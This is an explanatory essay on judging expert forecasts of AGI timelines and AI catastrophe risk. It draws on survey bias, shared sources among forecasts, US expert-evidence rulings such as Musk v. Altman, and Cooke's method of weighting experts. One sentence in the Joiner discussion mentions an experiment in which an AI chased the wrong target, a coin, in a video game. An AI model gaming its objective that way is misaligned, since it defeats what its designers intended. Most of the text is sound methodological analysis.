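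Readers can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other without waiting for outcomes. Hadshar found that those of the tournament's participants often weren't. About 26% of the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Two extra years can hardly explain the difference. A person whose answers change that much with the wording probably has no settled estimate.

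### Who answers and who doesn't

A panel's forecast also depends on who takes part. In the 2022 tournament, the "experts in the field" gave a median 9% chance of AGI by 2030, measured by whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that it existed. There were only five of these experts, so replacing one could have changed the median substantially.

Most people invited to large surveys never reply, which can bias the results. The response rate for the AI Impacts surveys was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and about 10% in 2024. If 20% of AI researchers were very worried about catastrophe, and 24% of them replied compared with 8% of the rest, the worried would make up 43% of respondents. They could equally be underrepresented, for example if the most worried researchers work at companies that discourage staff from answering surveys.

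A low response rate limits what anyone can conclude from a survey, though it doesn't show that the survey is wrong. If only 10% of those invited replied and half of the respondents hold some view, the share among all those invited could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. To narrow that range, a screener can check whether respondents resemble non-respondents in age, country and employer. A screener can also check whether people who replied only after several reminders gave different answers, since they are probably more like non-respondents than early repliers are.

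### Whether several forecasts are really one

Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier AGI dates is more credible because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it, and they call these methods independent. The methods do differ, but they are independent only if the forecasters also don't rely on one another or on the same data.

To test this, the screener lists what each forecast draws on.

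| Forecast | Main outside source |
|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 report | Estimates of the brain's computation and trends in computing |
| Davidson's 2023 model | Cotra's report |
| Tournament teams' dates for AGI, 2022 | Cotra's report and Holden Karnofsky's forecasts, among others |
| The AI Futures Project's original model of automated coding | METR's time horizons |

The first three forecasts share a source in Cotra's report. Hadshar notes that the tournament teams cited Cotra and Karnofsky as reasons to expect AGI sooner. Karnofsky had relied on Cotra's report. Astral Codex Ten describes how Davidson updated Cotra's model by adding the effect of AI improving itself, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra had badly underestimated the improvement in algorithms, so anyone who started from her date may have inherited the error. The AI Futures Project's model started from different data,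 so its agreement with these forecasts would be stronger evidence. Its agreement with another forecast that also extended METR's trend would be much weaker evidence.

Next, the screener asks each forecaster what they would predict if the shared source had never appeared. If they can't answer, she can check when the forecasts changed. If several changed in the month after a famous report, the report was probably the reason. She can also look for a shared mistake, such as the same misquoted figure, which two people are unlikely to make independently.

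Forecasts sometimes agree because the forecasters reacted to the same event. The release of ChatGPT could have moved surveys, markets and models together even if no forecaster had read another's work. Their agreement would then show that many people found the event significant, which is one piece of evidence rather than three. The formula for related questions also applies here. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more forecasts can't raise that above two.

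### Interests and motives

Almost everyone who forecasts AI has some interest in the answer. Predicting short timelines helps company leaders raise money from investors who hope for large returns. Safety researchers depend on donors and employers who take the danger seriously, and a researcher who came to doubt it might lose a career and many friends. Sceptics who have said for years that AI is overrated would have to admit a public mistake if they changed their minds. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that AI then made. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, called the prediction "pure fantasy".

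People can often cite a forecaster's interests either to discredit a forecast or to support it. When Evan Hubinger warns of extinction, he might help his employer, Anthropic, by making its product sound powerful, or hurt it by inviting regulation. Both effects are plausible, but neither changes the evidence for his 10% estimate.

A motive makes a forecaster's testimony less informative, but it doesn't make that testimony evidence for the opposite conclusion. Suppose an investor gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, then hears a company head predict that it will. Assuming the company head would make that prediction 90% of the time if it were true, the table shows what the investor should believe afterwards.

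| How often the company head would predict it if it were false | Investor's probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% (no motive to exaggerate) | 69% |
| 60% (a strong motive) | 27% |
| 90% (would say it regardless) | 20% |

In the last row, the investor has learned nothing and should stay at 20%. People who dismiss short timelines because executives profit from them often conclude that AGI must be far away, which doesn't follow. The records are also evidence against that conclusion. The superforecasters had less to gain from short timelines than the company leaders did, but according to Todd they underestimated progress far more than the leaders overestimated it.

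A financial stake can make a forecast more credible. Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as an informed bet by people who will lose money if they are wrong. This reasoning applies better to someone investing their own savings than to a founder spending other people's money. They also recommend that institutions that forecast AI be independent of the companies they make forecasts about, because the companies hold much of the data and outsiders can't easily see what the companies leave out.

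Forecasts that go against their author's interest deserve more trust, as when Lifland and Kokotajlo published a grade showing that their famous scenario was too fast. But the main reason to look into a forecaster's motives is to decide how much checking the forecast needs. If an expert has published the data and each step, the screener can test the argument as she would anyone else's, whatever the expert earns. If a company head says that unreleased models justify a date of 2028, the screener should ask to see the results. Without them, she has only the word of someone who profits from being believed, and she should discount the date heavily. She should treat a sceptic the same way if he cites private conversations with researchers to show that progress has stalled.

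## Excluding an expert's estimate: the rules courts use

American judges often have to decide whether an expert's opinion has enough support for a jury to hear it. In federal courts they apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and because they publish their reasons, a screener can see what leads them to throw an estimate out altogether. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) allows a witness with the right knowledge, skill, experience, training or education to give an opinion. The side that calls the witness must first show the judge that each of these is more likely than not:

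- (a) the expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) reliable principles and methods produced it;
- (d) the expert applied them reliably to the case, and the opinion reflects that.

A hypothetical lawsuit shows how each part works. A car accident leaves a translator unable to work, and she sues the driver for the income she would have earned until retirement. The driver's lawyers call an economist, who says that AI will replace translators by 2031, so she has lost only five years' pay. His training qualifies him to discuss the labour market, though perhaps not what AI will be able to translate. His opinion would help the jury because the award depends on how long her job would have lasted. Under (b), the judge asks what he relied on. Ten years of employment figures for translators might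 be sufficient, but a company's demonstration video would not. Under (c), the judge asks whether his method of predicting a date from those figures has worked for other occupations. Under (d), if his figures come from people who translate websites, the judge asks whether the method fits this translator, who translated contracts.

The phrase "more likely than not" applies to the support for the opinion, not to the event it predicts. If the economist had put the chance of replacement by 2031 at only 20%, the judge could still admit his testimony if his method for reaching that figure was probably reliable. She wouldn't have to agree with him. The committee that drafts the rule explains in its notes that an opinion can be reliable enough to hear and still be wrong, and that two experts with competing methods may both testify.

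The judge decides whether testimony is admissible, and the jury decides its weight, meaning how far to believe it. A screener does both, excluding forecasts that a judge would keep from the jury and discounting those that a juror would believe only in part. The committee amended the rule in 2023 because many judges had been treating objections that an expert had too little data or had misapplied a method as questions of weight, and letting the jury hear everything. The new wording makes clear that the judge must settle those objections first. Once the judge has found the expert's basis sufficient, an objection that the expert missed one study is a question of weight.

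The committee also reworded part (d) to stress that an opinion must stay within what the method can support, partly in response to forensic witnesses who had claimed to match marks or fibres with total certainty. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* recounts that Eric Lander, who co-chaired a review of forensic testimony for the president's science advisers, asked the committee to issue standards against overstatement. When he was told that it could do so only if it also changed the rule, he asked whether a change as small as a comma would be enough.

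### Daubert and Joiner

The judge's role as "gatekeeper" dates from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Under an older test, from a 1923 case, judges asked whether experts in the field generally accepted a technique. The Court ruled that acceptance was only one consideration, and that judges could also ask whether anyone had tested the technique, whether it had passed peer review, what its error rate was and whether any standards governed its use. One-year forecasts of AI test scores meet these criteria much better than forecasts of extinction, which have no measurable error rate.

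Four years later, in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court considered expert testimony that combined a weak analogy with a gap in the reasoning. Robert Joiner was an electrician in Thomasville, Georgia, who often had to put his hands and arms into the oil that cooled the city's transformers. Some of the oil contained PCBs, industrial chemicals that Congress had largely banned. Joiner developed lung cancer in 1991. He had smoked for about eight years, but his experts said that PCBs had probably contributed to the cancer. The Court's decision describes the studies they relied on.

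| Study | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Infant mice | Developed cancer after PCB injections | Massive, concentrated doses and a different type of cancer |
| Workers at an Italian capacitor plant | More lung cancer deaths than expected | The researchers saw no grounds for blaming exposure at the plant |
| Workers at a Monsanto PCB plant | Somewhat more lung cancer deaths than expected | Not statistically significant |
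| Workers at a Norwegian cable company | Significantly more lung cancer deaths | They had worked with mineral oil, and the study didn't mention PCBs |
| People exposed to PCBs in Japan | Significantly more lung cancer deaths | They had also eaten toxic rice oil |

The weak analogy was between Joiner and the mice. Joiner was an adult whose skin had touched diluted PCBs, while researchers had injected the mice in the stomach or abdomen soon after birth. No study had found that PCBs caused cancer in adult mice, and one of the experts admitted that no study had found that they did in any other species. These differences matter to the analogy because each bears on whether PCBs would act the same way in Joiner. His lawyers didn't explain why the mouse results should apply to him. They argued instead that animal studies can be a proper basis for an opinion, which wasn't in dispute.

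The human studies did not close the gap between the data and the experts' opinion. The Court acknowledged that experts commonly extrapolate from data, but held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so. The judge may find "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". A forecaster who argues from an experiment in which an AI ran past a coin in a video game to a prediction of human extinction has a similar gap to fill. Even if the experiment is sound, the argument needs the steps in between.

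Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed with part of the ruling. The experts had weighed all the evidence together, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses whether a chemical causes cancer, and had never claimed that any single study was enough. The trial judge had rejected the studies one at a time. Stevens thought an expert could reasonably have drawn an inference from the Italian and Monsanto studies combined. The majority answered that the studies were insufficient "individually or in combination", but explained only why each one was insufficient by itself.

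Stevens's objection matters for AI because people who forecast catastrophe usually offer several weak pieces of evidence, such as an experiment on a small model, an analogy and a survey. Weak evidence can add up when each piece bears on the conclusion and the pieces have different flaws. The Norwegian study wasn't about PCBs, so it would add nothing to Joiner's case however many other studies he offered. The screener should therefore ask the forecaster how the pieces combine before rejecting them one by one.

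### Kumho Tire and the expert's experience

Many experts rely on experience more than on studies, and for a time some courts exempted them from Daubert. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the exemption in *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999). A tyre had blown out on a minivan, killing one passenger, and the family sued the manufacturer. Their expert, Dennis Carlson, had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had worked at Michelin for ten years. He believed that a tyre driven with too little air or too much load shows at least two of four signs: extra wear on the shoulders, grooves near the rim, discoloured sides and marks on the rim. If he found fewer than two, and no other obvious cause, he blamed a defect.

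The tyre was at least four years old and bald in places, and it had two badly repaired punctures. It showed all four signs to some degree, but Carlson judged each too slight to count. The Court accepted that experienced people can often identify abuse by looking at a tyre, but it doubted that Carlson could do so for this one. He couldn't say whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000, yet he claimed to infer its history from tiny differences in wear. He had first inspected it on the morning of his deposition, after reaching his initial conclusions from photographs. Nobody showed that other tyre experts used his two-sign rule.

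Screeners can apply the same check to a forecast's precision. If a forecaster admits that she can't predict next year's test scores within a factor of two but dates AGI to a single year, she is claiming more precision on the harder task than on the easier one. She can't defend the date by pointing out that good forecasters use expert judgment, because Carlson's opinion was excluded even though good tyre experts do inspect tyres.

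The Court wanted experts to be as intellectually rigorous in court as in their ordinary work. It also warned that acceptance within a field proves little if the field itself is unreliable, and gave astrology as an example. Using a procedure that other AI forecasters accept therefore meets only part of the test, and someone must also show that the procedure works.

The rules committee added the three requirements about data, methods and application in 2000. According to its notes from that year, the more subjective and controversial the inquiry, the more likely a judge should be to exclude the opinion. The notes also state that a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how the experience leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis and how it applies to the facts. Hinton explains none of these in his remarks about a 10% risk of extinction. His experience is still a good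 basis for his views on how neural networks learn.

### Engilis and Rutledge

Two recent appeals show how strictly judges should apply the amended rule. In *Engilis v. Monsanto*, the family of Peter Engilis blamed his blood cancer on the weedkiller Roundup. Their expert used differential etiology, a method of listing the possible causes of an illness and ruling them out until one remains. Product Law Perspective (2025) reports that the expert conceded under cross-examination that he had not examined Engilis and could not say whether Engilis was obese. Some medical studies link obesity to this cancer, but the expert maintained that in his clinical experience it played no part.

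The trial judge excluded the opinion and, since the family had no other admissible evidence of the cause, decided the case for Monsanto without a trial. The Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the decision. It held that there is no presumption in favour of admitting expert opinion, so the side offering it must always prove that it meets the rule. The expert had used an established method but had not reliably ruled out obesity as a cause.

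METR's view that AI's help caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic raises a similar problem, because the company had also added staff and computing power. A screener should accept that part of the claim only if METR supplies evidence that it separated these causes. Courts do not require an expert to rule out every conceivable cause. If the expert has reasonably ruled out the most obvious ones, the others affect only how much weight the expert's opinion gets.

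The other appeal went largely the opposite way. Parents claimed that taking acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, during pregnancy had caused autism or attention-deficit disorder in their children. A trial judge in New York excluded all five of their original experts. In July 2026, the Second Circuit restored three of them in *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co*. The court held that the judge had gone too far in excluding these three, because they had used methods that other scientists in their fields use and had interpreted the evidence in a way that scientists can reasonably dispute.

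The court still excluded two experts. One used the Bradford Hill criteria, which epidemiologists use to judge whether a statistical association is causal, but had not properly weighed them or drawn them together. The other said the drug was risky above a certain dose and duration, but did not explain how he got that threshold from the studies. Together these rulings partly answer Stevens, because they let an expert base a conclusion on many inconclusive studies if the expert weighs them and shows how.

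According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen*, the court wanted to limit overzealous gatekeeping and told judges to find a middle ground. In *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal* (2026), litigation attorney Eric Alexander objects that the court asked whether the experts' methods were generally accepted, when the 2023 amendment requires judges to check how experts applied them. The two exclusions count against this criticism, since both experts failed because of how they applied their methods. But the decision gives more protection to experts in fields with settled methods. Experts who forecast AI catastrophes have little that compares with the Bradford Hill criteria, so they would have to defend their methods as well as how they used them.

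### Musk v. Altman

In March 2026, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, applied these rules to an expert on AI risk. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that they broke their charitable commitments by pursuing profit. He wanted the jury to hear from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for almost fifty years. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell. According to Local News Matters, it argued at a pretrial hearing that his opinions were only personal views, though it didn't dispute his credentials.

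Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled on 25 March. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) addresses Russell's four opinions separately.

| Russell's opinion | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is powerful and transformative | Admitted | He is qualified, and it relates directly to Musk's case |
| Without investment and progress in understanding and controlling it, AI poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and effects on whole systems | Admitted | The same |
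| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Admitted | His experience, including work on AI policy, and evidence of massive private investment |
| If people don't adequately address the risks, they could become catastrophic | Excluded | It relied on extinction probabilities that he relayed from others, and these could unfairly prejudice the jury |

OpenAI argued that the third opinion rested only on Russell's word and an anonymous news article. The judge disagreed. She cited private investment, which is good evidence of what companies want, but she cited nothing comparable for governments. A screener might accept the opinion's claim about companies and discount its claim about governments.

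She excluded the fourth on two grounds. The first was hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and used to prove that what it asserts is true. Russell's report cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed at the hearing that Russell did not adopt them as his own. An expert, she wrote, cannot be "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay". The second ground was Rule 403, which allows a judge to exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. She found that it did here to the extent that the opinion relied on unsupported assertions of such probabilities.

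Gonzalez Rogers excluded Russell's entire fourth opinion, although her reasons concerned the numbers he had cited for it. The opinion said only that neglected risks could become catastrophic, a very modest claim that needed no percentage. She admitted his opinion that AI poses substantial risks, and she did not find that the risk of catastrophe is unreal or that nobody could ever give admissible evidence about it.

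Under Rule 703, an expert can rely on inadmissible material if others in the field would reasonably rely on it, and the notes to Rule 702 count other experts' reliable opinions as data. Russell could therefore have examined how each probability was reached, explained which ones he trusted, and given his own figure. Opposing lawyers could then have questioned him about that figure, but nobody in the courtroom could explain or defend the ones he had merely passed on.

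An unconfirmed press account has OpenAI's lawyer attributing to Russell a risk of 1% to 3% a year for ten years. If the yearly risk is p and stays constant, the chance of catastrophe within ten years is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which comes to about 10% at 1% a year and 26% at 3%. These totals sound much more alarming than the yearly figures, so a screener should convert every estimate to the same period before comparing it with others. The attribution conflicts with the judge's order, in which Musk's side says that Russell adopted no such probabilities. The lawyer may have been describing a figure that Russell had only cited. The order is the better evidence, and nobody should quote 10% to 26% as Russell's forecast.

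### The damages expert's 50 to 75%

The judge did not object to rough percentages as such. In the same order, she admitted an estimate by Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value was attributable to Musk's contributions. Wazzan had considered Musk's share of OpenAI's early funding, his non-monetary contributions, the stake a 2017 draft would have given him, and his current stake in his own AI company, xAI. OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft objected that Wazzan had not used an accepted method and had picked convenient factors.

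Gonzalez Rogers answered that a new method was acceptable because the circumstances were new. Wazzan had explained why each factor was relevant and how the factors led to his range, and he had drawn on financial literature and his experience of funding start-ups. Whether he had chosen the factors selectively affected only the weight of his testimony, which was for the jury to decide. She declined to exclude his estimate even though the result did not persuade her. At the hearing she had said that the claim rested on "numbers out of the air", according to the Financial Times' *Musk’s $134bn claim against OpenAI rests on ‘numbers out of the air’* (2026).

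One can criticise the contrast. A founder's stake in xAI is poor evidence of what he contributed to OpenAI, and a judge who read the 2023 amendment strictly might have asked for more before leaving such doubts to the jury. But Wazzan vouched for his figure and had published his steps, so the other side could challenge each one. He also assumed that the defendants were liable, as damages experts may, and calculated only what they would then owe. Quoting the 50% to 75% as a judgment on whether Musk should win would omit the estimate's main condition.

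### Russell's testimony

Shortly before Russell testified, the judge repeated that he could not discuss extinction or catastrophe. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, argued for including these risks. Russell testified on 4 May as Musk's only expert witness on AI technology itself. eWEEK's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) describes his evidence as a serious framework for thinking about the competition to build AGI, but one that did not reach the central legal question.

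He could also talk about more ordinary harms. Techyes' *Individual vs. systemic risk* (2026) reports that he mentioned discrimination by algorithms, AI that reinforces people's delusions, and large-scale job losses. It is a repost of a live blog, so it is weaker evidence than the order. He expected the job losses to accelerate, and an opposing lawyer objected that this was speculative. This was also a forecast, but people can check it against employment figures within a few years.

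### An exclusion checklist for readers

The cases suggest eight questions to ask about any estimate in a report. The screener should ask them of each claim separately, as Gonzalez Rogers did, because one bad number does not necessarily discredit the expert's other claims.

| Question | Source in the law | Reason to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Does the expert adopt the number? | Musk v. Altman | The expert only repeats figures from others and defends none of them |
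| Is the expert qualified for this step? | Rule 702, opening words | A computer scientist estimates how easily a virus spreads |
| Does the estimate bear on the decision? | Rule 702(a) | The decision concerns hospital jobs, and the forecast concerns coding tests |
| Are there enough data? | Rule 702(b), Joiner | One demonstration supports a claim about the whole economy |
| Does the method work where people can check it? | Rule 702(c), Daubert | The expert names no method, or one that has repeatedly failed |
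| Does the conclusion stay within the method? | Rule 702(d), Joiner, Kumho Tire | Rough inputs produce an exact date |
| Has the expert ruled out obvious alternatives? | Engilis | A model's score rose, and nobody checked whether it had trained on the answers |
| Would the expert accept this reasoning in ordinary work? | Kumho Tire | A scientist offers the press a figure that she would reject in a paper |

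The expert has to supply the reasons for an estimate. If a report gives a probability without reasons, the screener may look for them elsewhere, but she shouldn't invent them and credit the author. One serious failure is enough to exclude an estimate, because a single unreliable step makes the conclusion unreliable. A smaller defect, such as an overlooked study, is a reason to give the estimate less weight.

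Carlsmith's estimate shows how a screener can use these questions to keep part of a forecast and exclude the rest. He adopted the 5% as his own and explained each step, so he passes the first question. A strict judge would doubt the method because nobody can check it against known catastrophes. The screener can exclude 5% as a precise estimate and keep his much wider range as one informed person's view. Someone who puts the risk at exactly zero has to answer the same questions, and will probably fail the one about whether the conclusion stays within the evidence.

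### Where a court's test fits policy badly

The two grounds for excluding Russell's fourth opinion, hearsay and unfair prejudice, don't fully apply to a government office. Courts restrict hearsay largely because lawyers can't cross-examine someone who isn't there. An official who finds a probability repeated from another source can look up the original and screen that instead, though she shouldn't count the two as separate estimates. Unfair prejudice is even less relevant to an official working on extinction policy, because extinction is the subject of her work, whereas mentioning it might distract jurors from a dispute about a charity's money.

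Courts also have a default outcome. When a judge excludes a plaintiff's only expert on causation, the defendant usually wins, as Monsanto did against Engilis. But a government that excludes every estimate of AI risk must still decide whether to restrict AI.

The acetaminophen dispute shows that the strength of evidence needed depends on the decision. In 2021, thirteen scientists published a statement, which 78 others signed, advising pregnant women to use the drug at the lowest effective dose for the shortest possible time. They thought the evidence justified caution, even though it didn't allow them to infer that the drug causes autism or attention-deficit disorder. Other scientists objected that the advice might lead women to leave pain or fever untreated or to take something more dangerous. Officials who propose precautions against AI face the same kind of argument about the harms of acting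 and of waiting, which a ruling on admissibility doesn't settle. The Second Circuit said it was not deciding whether the drug caused the disorders or how policymakers should regulate it.

A ruling is also weaker evidence about the science than people may assume. Appeals courts give trial judges wide discretion, so two judges could reach opposite decisions on the same expert and both could be upheld. Stevens pointed out that the U.S. Supreme Court had never said it would have been wrong to admit Joiner's experts. Citing *Musk v. Altman* as proof that probabilities of extinction are worthless would be a mistake, as would treating Wazzan's percentage as sound because a judge admitted it.

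Readers of reports should be stricter than judges in one respect. A judge can admit shaky evidence knowing that opposing lawyers will attack it and call their own experts, while a minister may see only a two-page summary with nobody to argue against it. In other respects, readers can be more flexible. A judge must either admit an opinion or exclude it, and some statistical methods similarly give no weight to experts who fall below a cut-off. An official can instead use a poorly supported forecast to decide what to investigate, pay for a test of the weakest step in its reasoning, and revisit the estimate when the result comes in.

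## Weighting the estimates that are kept

After excluding the unsupported estimates, a screener may still have several that disagree. Suppose three experts put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. She can average them, drop the outliers or give some experts more weight, and her choice can change the combined estimate more than tenfold.

| Rule | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.0% |
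| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.3% |
| Median, which drops the highest and the lowest | 1.0% |
| Arithmetic mean after dropping only the highest | 0.55% |

### Averaging, trimming and discounting

The arithmetic mean is the right rule if one of the experts understands the problem and the screener has no idea which. Each of the three estimates then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the overall risk is their mean, 7.0%. The rule also suits decisions about how much to spend on prevention, since expected losses average in the same way. Its weakness is that a single estimate of 20% keeps the mean of three at 6.7% or higher, however good the other experts' reasons are.

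The geometric mean works with odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. The screener multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back:

(0.001001 × 0.0101 × 0.25)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0136, and 0.0136 / 1.0136 ≈ 1.3%

She uses odds because the geometric means of the probabilities don't add up to 100%. They are 1.3% for a catastrophe and 92.5% for no catastrophe, which leaves about 6% unaccounted for.

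The best argument for taking the geometric mean of the odds is that the screener gets the same result whether she averages before or after the experts take new evidence into account. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, note that advocates of geometric averaging call this property "externally Bayesian". If an experiment doubles every expert's odds, the geometric mean also doubles, and she gets 2.7% either way. The arithmetic mean gives 11.8% if the experts update first and 13.1% if she updates their average. But if the lowest estimate had been one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall to 0.014%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at 7.0%. The screener should use the geometric mean only if she believes that every expert chose even the order of magnitude with care.

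Trimming protects against typing errors and misread questions, as long as it removes estimates from both ends. Anyone who drops only the highest estimate has already decided that high estimates are wrong. Even trimming both ends can remove the best forecaster. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most of the LEAP panel's but still far too low, so dropping the highest forecasts would have made that panel less accurate.

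The screener can instead keep every estimate and discount those with weak support. If the 20% came from an interview and the other two experts had published their reasoning, she might give it half weight. The arithmetic mean would then be 4.4%. If the 0.1% were the unsupported figure, the same discount would raise the mean to 8.4%. The size of the discount is also a judgment, and she could easily be harsher on a number she dislikes. A colleague can reduce this risk by showing her the reasoning with the number hidden.

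Averaging the ends of two experts' date ranges can produce a range that neither believes. Suppose one expert is 90% sure AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2029, and another is 90% sure it will arrive between 2045 and 2055. Averaging the ends gives 2036 to 2042, a period both experts consider unlikely. The screener should instead average the probabilities they give to each year, as AI Impacts did with its respondents' curves. Colson and Cooke report that averaging the ends of ranges failed a test of accuracy in 18 of 33 expert studies.

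### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for weighting experts by performance, which he called the classical model. Analysts have used it to assess nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Before the real questions, the experts answer test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.

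For each test question, an expert gives three values, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These values divide the range of possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should have on average 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true answers in these intervals.

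The calibration score measures how far the actual split is from the expected one. The analyst first calculates

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers in an interval, p is the share expected there, and an empty interval adds nothing. For an expert whose answers split 0, 5, 5, 0,

T = 20 × (0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)) ≈ 2.1

The score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T, which is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Here it is about 0.55. If the answers split 3, 2, 2, 3 instead, six of them fall outside the expert's 90% ranges, when she should have expected one, so T rises to 15.0 and the score falls to about 0.002.

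An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how it works. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If r is the share of this range that one of the expert's intervals covers, her information score for the question is

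Σ p ln(p/r)

and the analyst averages this over all the questions. For example, suppose the question is what AI will score on a test and the range runs from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 has spread her probability evenly and scores zero. One who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off (0.05 in the table) get no weight.

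| Expert | True answers in each interval | T | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 72% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 28% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0% |

Expert C would have received about 0.5% of the weight even without a cut-off. The calibration scores of experts on the same panel often differ by a factor of thousands, while their information scores differ much less, so an expert can rarely make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

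In practice, the analyst tries several cut-offs instead of fixing one at 0.05. She scores each resulting combination as if it were another expert and keeps the cut-off whose combination does best on the test questions. This can leave very few experts. A cut-off above 0.10 would give expert A all the weight, and a single expert got all the weight in 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed. Finally, the analyst multiplies each expert's probability distribution for the real question by that expert's weight and adds up the weighted distributions.

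Cooke doesn't use the Brier score because someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same score whether the coin lands heads 50 or 100 times out of 100. His method compares the whole set of answers with the stated probabilities, so it would score the two cases differently.

### The evidence against equal weights

Weighting experts equally requires no test questions and prevents the analyst from favouring particular experts, but it gives bad forecasters as much influence as good ones. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

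The early evidence for performance weights was weak because, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, researchers had judged Cooke's method by its own scoring formula and on the same questions they had used to set the weights. Later researchers set the weights with some of the test questions and scored the result on the rest. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the comparison and found that performance weights did better in 42 of 49.

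Performance weights did better in these comparisons because they produced narrower ranges. Their calibration was worse, with an average score of 0.43 on the questions held back for testing, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises, such as an official planning emergency stocks, might therefore prefer equal weights. Performance weights roughly doubled the combined score when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but raised it by only about 20% otherwise.

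Holding back questions doesn't answer the objection that the method was judged by its own formula. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis that instead measured the distance between the middle of the combined forecast and the truth. Performance-weighted forecasts were closer than equally weighted ones in 74% of the comparisons.

Much of the gain in accuracy comes from combining the experts' full distributions instead of following the usual practice of averaging their best guesses. Cooke and colleagues found that combining the distributions with equal weights and taking the median made the typical error about 32% smaller than averaging best guesses did, while using performance weights made it about 39% smaller. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their middle values averaged 533, but the median of their combined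 distributions was close to the true number, 200. A panel on AI can get most of this benefit by asking for ranges, without any test questions.

Independent researchers have found less support for performance weights. Robert Clemen, the first to hold back questions, found that they beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none across 40. These researchers held back one question at a time, which Cooke considers unfair to his method. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight. Holding back one tail makes the first expert look better, so the combined forecast gives that tail only a 32% chance. Holding back one head makes the second expert look better, so that head also gets only a 32% chance. Cooke's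 objection is sound, but he also co-wrote both of the favourable reviews. For inflation forecasts, *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) describes equal weights as difficult to beat in practice.

Critics complain that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one that always rewards honesty. With ten questions, an expert who knew all the answers could raise her score from 0.55 to 0.83 by setting one range too high to include the true answer and another too low. Colson and Cooke reply that the full weighting rule rewards honesty in the long run, but few experts will answer enough questions for that to help.

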